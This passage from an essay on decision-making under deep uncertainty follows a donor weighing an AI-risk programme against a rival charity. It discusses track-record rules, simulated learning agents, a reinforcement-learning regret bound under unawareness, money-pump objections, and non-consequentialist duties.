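Some of these side effects sound far-fetched for one cautious donor. But DiGiovanni can reply that the benefit she is comparing them with also depends on a long chain of events, since the study has to succeed and somebody has to use it well. He accepts that anyone who can justify saving without arbitrary guesses should save rather than choose more popular interventions whose justification relies on such guesses. The donor has the best chance of justifying saving that way if the study is quick and private, because then it affects little besides her own decision.

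### Following rules that worked before

Brian Tomasik imagines someone in 1800 who wanted to do as much good as possible. They couldn't have foreseen nuclear weapons or computers, but might have guessed that world peace, philosophical reflection, wisdom and institutions that benefit everyone were worth promoting. In hindsight, that looks like a good guess. Tomasik suggests that promoting the same things may be among the best options now.

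Under such a rule, the donor has reason to fund the programme if it mainly helps rival developers cooperate, and reason not to if it mainly gives one of them an advantage. The rule may lead her to give to a peace charity instead. It depends on the assumption that whatever made peace and reflection valuable through the surprises of the last two centuries will also make them valuable through future ones.

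DiGiovanni objects that success on a small scale is weak evidence about success on a much larger one. How well people lived on one planet over two centuries depended largely on economics, politics and health. The total welfare of all beings for as long as any exist might depend on the values of powerful AIs, or on what happens in other solar systems. Whether those two centuries count as a success also depends on the goal. A missionary in 1800 who wanted to save souls might regard the spread of philosophical reflection as a disaster. Someone who counts the welfare of farmed animals may be unsure whether two centuries of growing prosperity did more good than harm.

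The donor would repeat the mistake about sweetening if they relied on weak evidence just because it is still evidence. A peaceful track record worth 5 units wouldn't settle a comparison that runs from −54 to 70. To get better evidence, DiGiovanni suggests testing forecasting methods in fields where people discover important new considerations at different rates. If some methods kept working in fields where such discoveries are more frequent, the donor would have a better reason to trust them about a future full of surprises.

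Another rule is to prefer simple arguments, because each extra step is another chance to be wrong. Suppose each step in an argument has an even chance of being right. A one-step effect is then real with probability 1/2, and a five-step effect with probability 1/32. This would justify ignoring complicated effects if there were only a few of them, or if they cancelled out. But 32 five-step effects of the same size, all in the same direction, would together matter twice as much as the single one-step effect. The donor would need to know roughly how many complicated effects there are and their overall direction, and she doesn't know this about effects she hasn't thought of.

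### Trying things and learning from them

Some critics, including Carl Shulman, say that people make better decisions in practice if they commit to precise probabilities. DiGiovanni answers that this is circular, because judging which decisions are better already requires precise probabilities or something equivalent. *The Learning Trap* (dan.pandori, 2026), an entry in the 2026 competition, simulates the decision-makers in an attempt to resolve this disagreement, and reports results from three models. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 designed the simulations and wrote the whole essay. dan.pandori reproduced the results and chose the line of argument from several that Claude proposed.

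In the first model, an agent can choose among ten interventions or do nothing, which is worth zero. Each intervention has a fixed value drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so about half are harmful. Whenever the agent tries one, it sees a noisy measurement of that value. It makes 500 choices, and the simulation repeats the whole process 300 times.

| Agent | How it chooses | Average total value |
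|---|---|---|
| Precise Bayesian | Uses one probability distribution and favours whatever might be best | about 661 |
| Free picker | Uses a set of distributions and picks at random among the options not beaten | about 670 |
| Defaulter | Uses the same set, but does nothing unless an intervention is better than zero under every distribution | 0 |
| Random chooser | Ignores what it observes | about 0 |

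The defaulter never acted in any of the 300 runs. Its estimates began wide enough to include both harm and benefit, and they stayed that way because it never tried anything. The free picker began with the same beliefs and 11 unbeaten options, including doing nothing. By the hundredth choice it had fewer than two left on average, and by the end it had one. The small gap between the free picker and the precise Bayesian was noise. When the average intervention was harmful and the measurements were noisier, the two agents that learned still did well and the defaulter still got nothing.

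So incomparability did the free picker almost no harm, and the defaulter's losses came from choosing inaction whenever the options were incomparable. DiGiovanni replied that he had never recommended inaction, since it is no better than any other option if the options are incomparable. The result is still a useful warning to a donor who thinks that "I can't tell" means "do nothing".

The second model removes the feedback. An agent chooses once between two actions with equal and opposite values and never observes the result. Over 200,000 trials, acting on a precise best guess gained 0.001 units on average, the same as tossing a coin. The essay concedes that DiGiovanni is right about such cases. The lack of benefit isn't surprising, because the model draws the guess independently of the truth. Someone who thinks her guesses are slightly better than chance would reject that assumption.

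The third model compares two policies. An agent can stay in a familiar field worth 1 unit per period, or explore an unfamiliar one. If the new field is favourable, it is worth 2 units per period from then on. If it is harmful, the agent loses 50 units once and returns to the familiar field. Exploring is the better policy if the probability that the new field is favourable is high enough, and the threshold falls as the agent has more time to use what it learns. The threshold is 0.84 for an agent with 10 periods, 0.34 for one with 100, and 0.09 for one with 500.

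Suppose the agent can say only that the probability is between 0.15 and 0.9. With 500 periods, exploring is better throughout that range, so the agent can compare the two policies even though it can't say whether the field is favourable.

DiGiovanni has two main replies. One is that the model's agent learns everything it needs from a single visit, whereas discovering some new considerations is much easier than discovering all those that could reverse the comparison. The other is that nobody knows how many periods there will be. If the agent can't say whether it has 100 or 500, it has to include cases where the threshold is 0.34, and its range of probabilities then falls on both sides of the threshold.

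The model also assumes that the agent survives its mistake, and a longer future makes exploring more attractive only if it does. If a harmful field ended the run instead, a cautious agent would collect 1 unit in every period, while an explorer would collect either 2 units per period or almost nothing. The threshold could then never fall below one half, however long the horizon. With a range from 0.15 to 0.9, the options would again be incomparable.

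A mathematical result about AI agents depends on a similar condition. *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studies reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards. Such an agent normally keeps an estimated value for every state it might reach. The agent in this paper can reach a state it has no estimate for, like a spacecraft leaving its home planet for the first time. It then adds the state, gives it the average of its estimates for the known states, and corrects that estimate with experience.

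They measure the agent's regret, the total reward it loses compared with an agent that follows the best possible policy from the start. With *S* states, *A* actions, *T* attempts and *H* steps in each attempt, the regret grows no faster, apart from logarithmic factors, than:

√(*H*³*SAT*) + *H*⁴*SA* + *H*²*S*√*T*

The last term is the extra loss from starting with an incomplete list. For a fixed environment, no term grows faster than the square root of *T*, so the average loss per attempt shrinks towards zero as *T* grows. With high probability, the agent discovers every state within the first √*T* attempts, or the first 100 out of 10,000.

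This proves that an agent can learn its way out of unawareness, but only under generous assumptions. The agent returns to its starting point after every attempt, and any action might lead from any state to any other, so no state is ever out of reach and no mistake is permanent. Zhu and colleagues also assume a "homeland condition", under which undiscovered states are very probably no better than the average known one. This makes the average a safe starting estimate for their method, which relies on never underestimating a state. It doesn't give the donor a reason to value her catch-all at an average, because she isn't using that value to encourage exploration and won't get 10,000 attempts.

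Both results give the donor another reason to fund the programme in stages, starting with a small trial. The trial would let her test the parts of her estimate that depend on observable evidence, such as whether developers use the programme's research. But she couldn't use it to find out whether the programme made a permanent catastrophe more likely, because such a catastrophe would happen only once, and too late to inform her choice.

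### Whether incomparability is acceptable at all

All these approaches assume that two options can be incomparable. Some philosophers think this is a mistake. The simplest objection is that the donor always has to choose something. DiGiovanni agrees that she does, but replies that being forced to choose doesn't give her a reason to think her choice has better consequences. Someone who has to name a card drawn from a shuffled pack can do so without believing that one guess is better than another.

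A money pump is a more serious threat. Suppose the donor has arranged to fund the programme, and someone offers to swap it for the rival. She may accept, since the two are incomparable. He then offers to swap the rival for the version of the programme that wastes 5 units on a launch party. That version is also incomparable with the rival, so she may accept again. If she makes both swaps, she loses 5 units and gains nothing.

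Johan Gustafsson uses arguments of this kind to defend the view that a rational person can compare any two options. The arguments depend on the assumption that at each step she should consider only the options she still has. DiGiovanni finds that assumption far less plausible than his own premise about what justifies a preference. Kollin and colleagues show how to do without it, using Wlodek Rabinowicz's idea of wise choice. The donor assesses whole plans before she begins, and rules out swapping twice because keeping the original programme is better under every distribution. She can still swap once and stop, or not swap at all, and she never has to pick something worse than another available option.

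Bracketing needs this defence even more, because it can rank options in a circle. Suppose again that nobody knows how likely an event is:

| | Person 1 | Person 2 if the event happens | Person 2 if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| B | 1 | 20 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 20 |

Between A and B, the effect on person 2 is unclear, so only the effect on person 1 counts, and A wins. B beats C in the same way. But C is clearly better than A for person 2, by enough to outweigh person 1's loss, so C beats A. Someone who followed these rankings could pay to switch from one option to the next and end up where they started. Kollin and colleagues avoid this by first ruling out every plan that would require a clearly worse choice at some point, then applying bracketing to the plans that remain. They aren't sure they have found the best version of the rule, and suspect that it will sometimes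 fail to recommend gathering information when it should.

DiGiovanni also lists an objection about deference to one's better-informed self, which he traces to Caspar Hare (2010) and to Tarsney and co-authors (2025). Suppose someone tosses a fair coin, out of the donor's sight, to decide which of two envelopes will fund the programme and which will fund the rival, then adds 5 units to the first envelope. She should surely take the first, because it is worth 5 units more on average under each of her distributions. Yet she knows that she would no longer prefer it if she learned how the coin had landed, because the envelopes would be incomparable either way. The first envelope's lead would range from −49 to 75 if it funds the programme, and from −65 to 59 if it funds the rival.

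So she prefers an option that she knows her better-informed self wouldn't prefer. If she could compare every pair of options by a single expected value, this could never happen. DiGiovanni replies that principles about deference don't concern the consequences of the programme or the rival, so they can't justify preferring either. He gives the same answer to the money pump.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the objection shows which option she should fund, but it doesn't solve the puzzle about the envelopes. She still has to give up either the preference for an extra 5 units or the principle that she should agree with her better-informed self. Giving up the principle is a problem because a similar principle was the reason for her to raise her credence in the catch-all as soon as she expected to raise it later. She might apply the principle only when her better-informed self has a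 definite preference. That seems reasonable, although she would be conceding that the original principle was too strong.

### Reasons that don't depend on total consequences

Even if DiGiovanni is right about total consequences, the donor may have other reasons to choose one option. If she promised the rival charity her money, she has a reason to keep her word. If the total consequences favour neither option, her promise doesn't have to outweigh them, however small it is next to the future of civilisation.

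Duties to people now alive are harder to apply, because the programme is supposed to protect them too. Suppose it works as intended and cuts the risk of catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points. If the donor counts only people now alive, the programme is better than the rival's sure 10 units if those people would lose more than 100,000 units in a catastrophe, a tenth of the total loss in the example. If nearly all the value is estimated to lie in future generations, people now alive would lose much less than that, and the donor should choose the rival if its benefits go to people alive today.

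Other duties apply even when nobody can say which option is better. The charity that runs the programme should tell the donor if it can't rule out doing net harm. Similarly, DiGiovanni thinks that people who work on AI risk because nobody has offered them anything better should say so, and not claim to have weighed up all the consequences. AI developers who believe that a system has a 10% chance of killing everyone alive have a strong reason not to expose people to that risk without their consent, whatever the far future might be worth.
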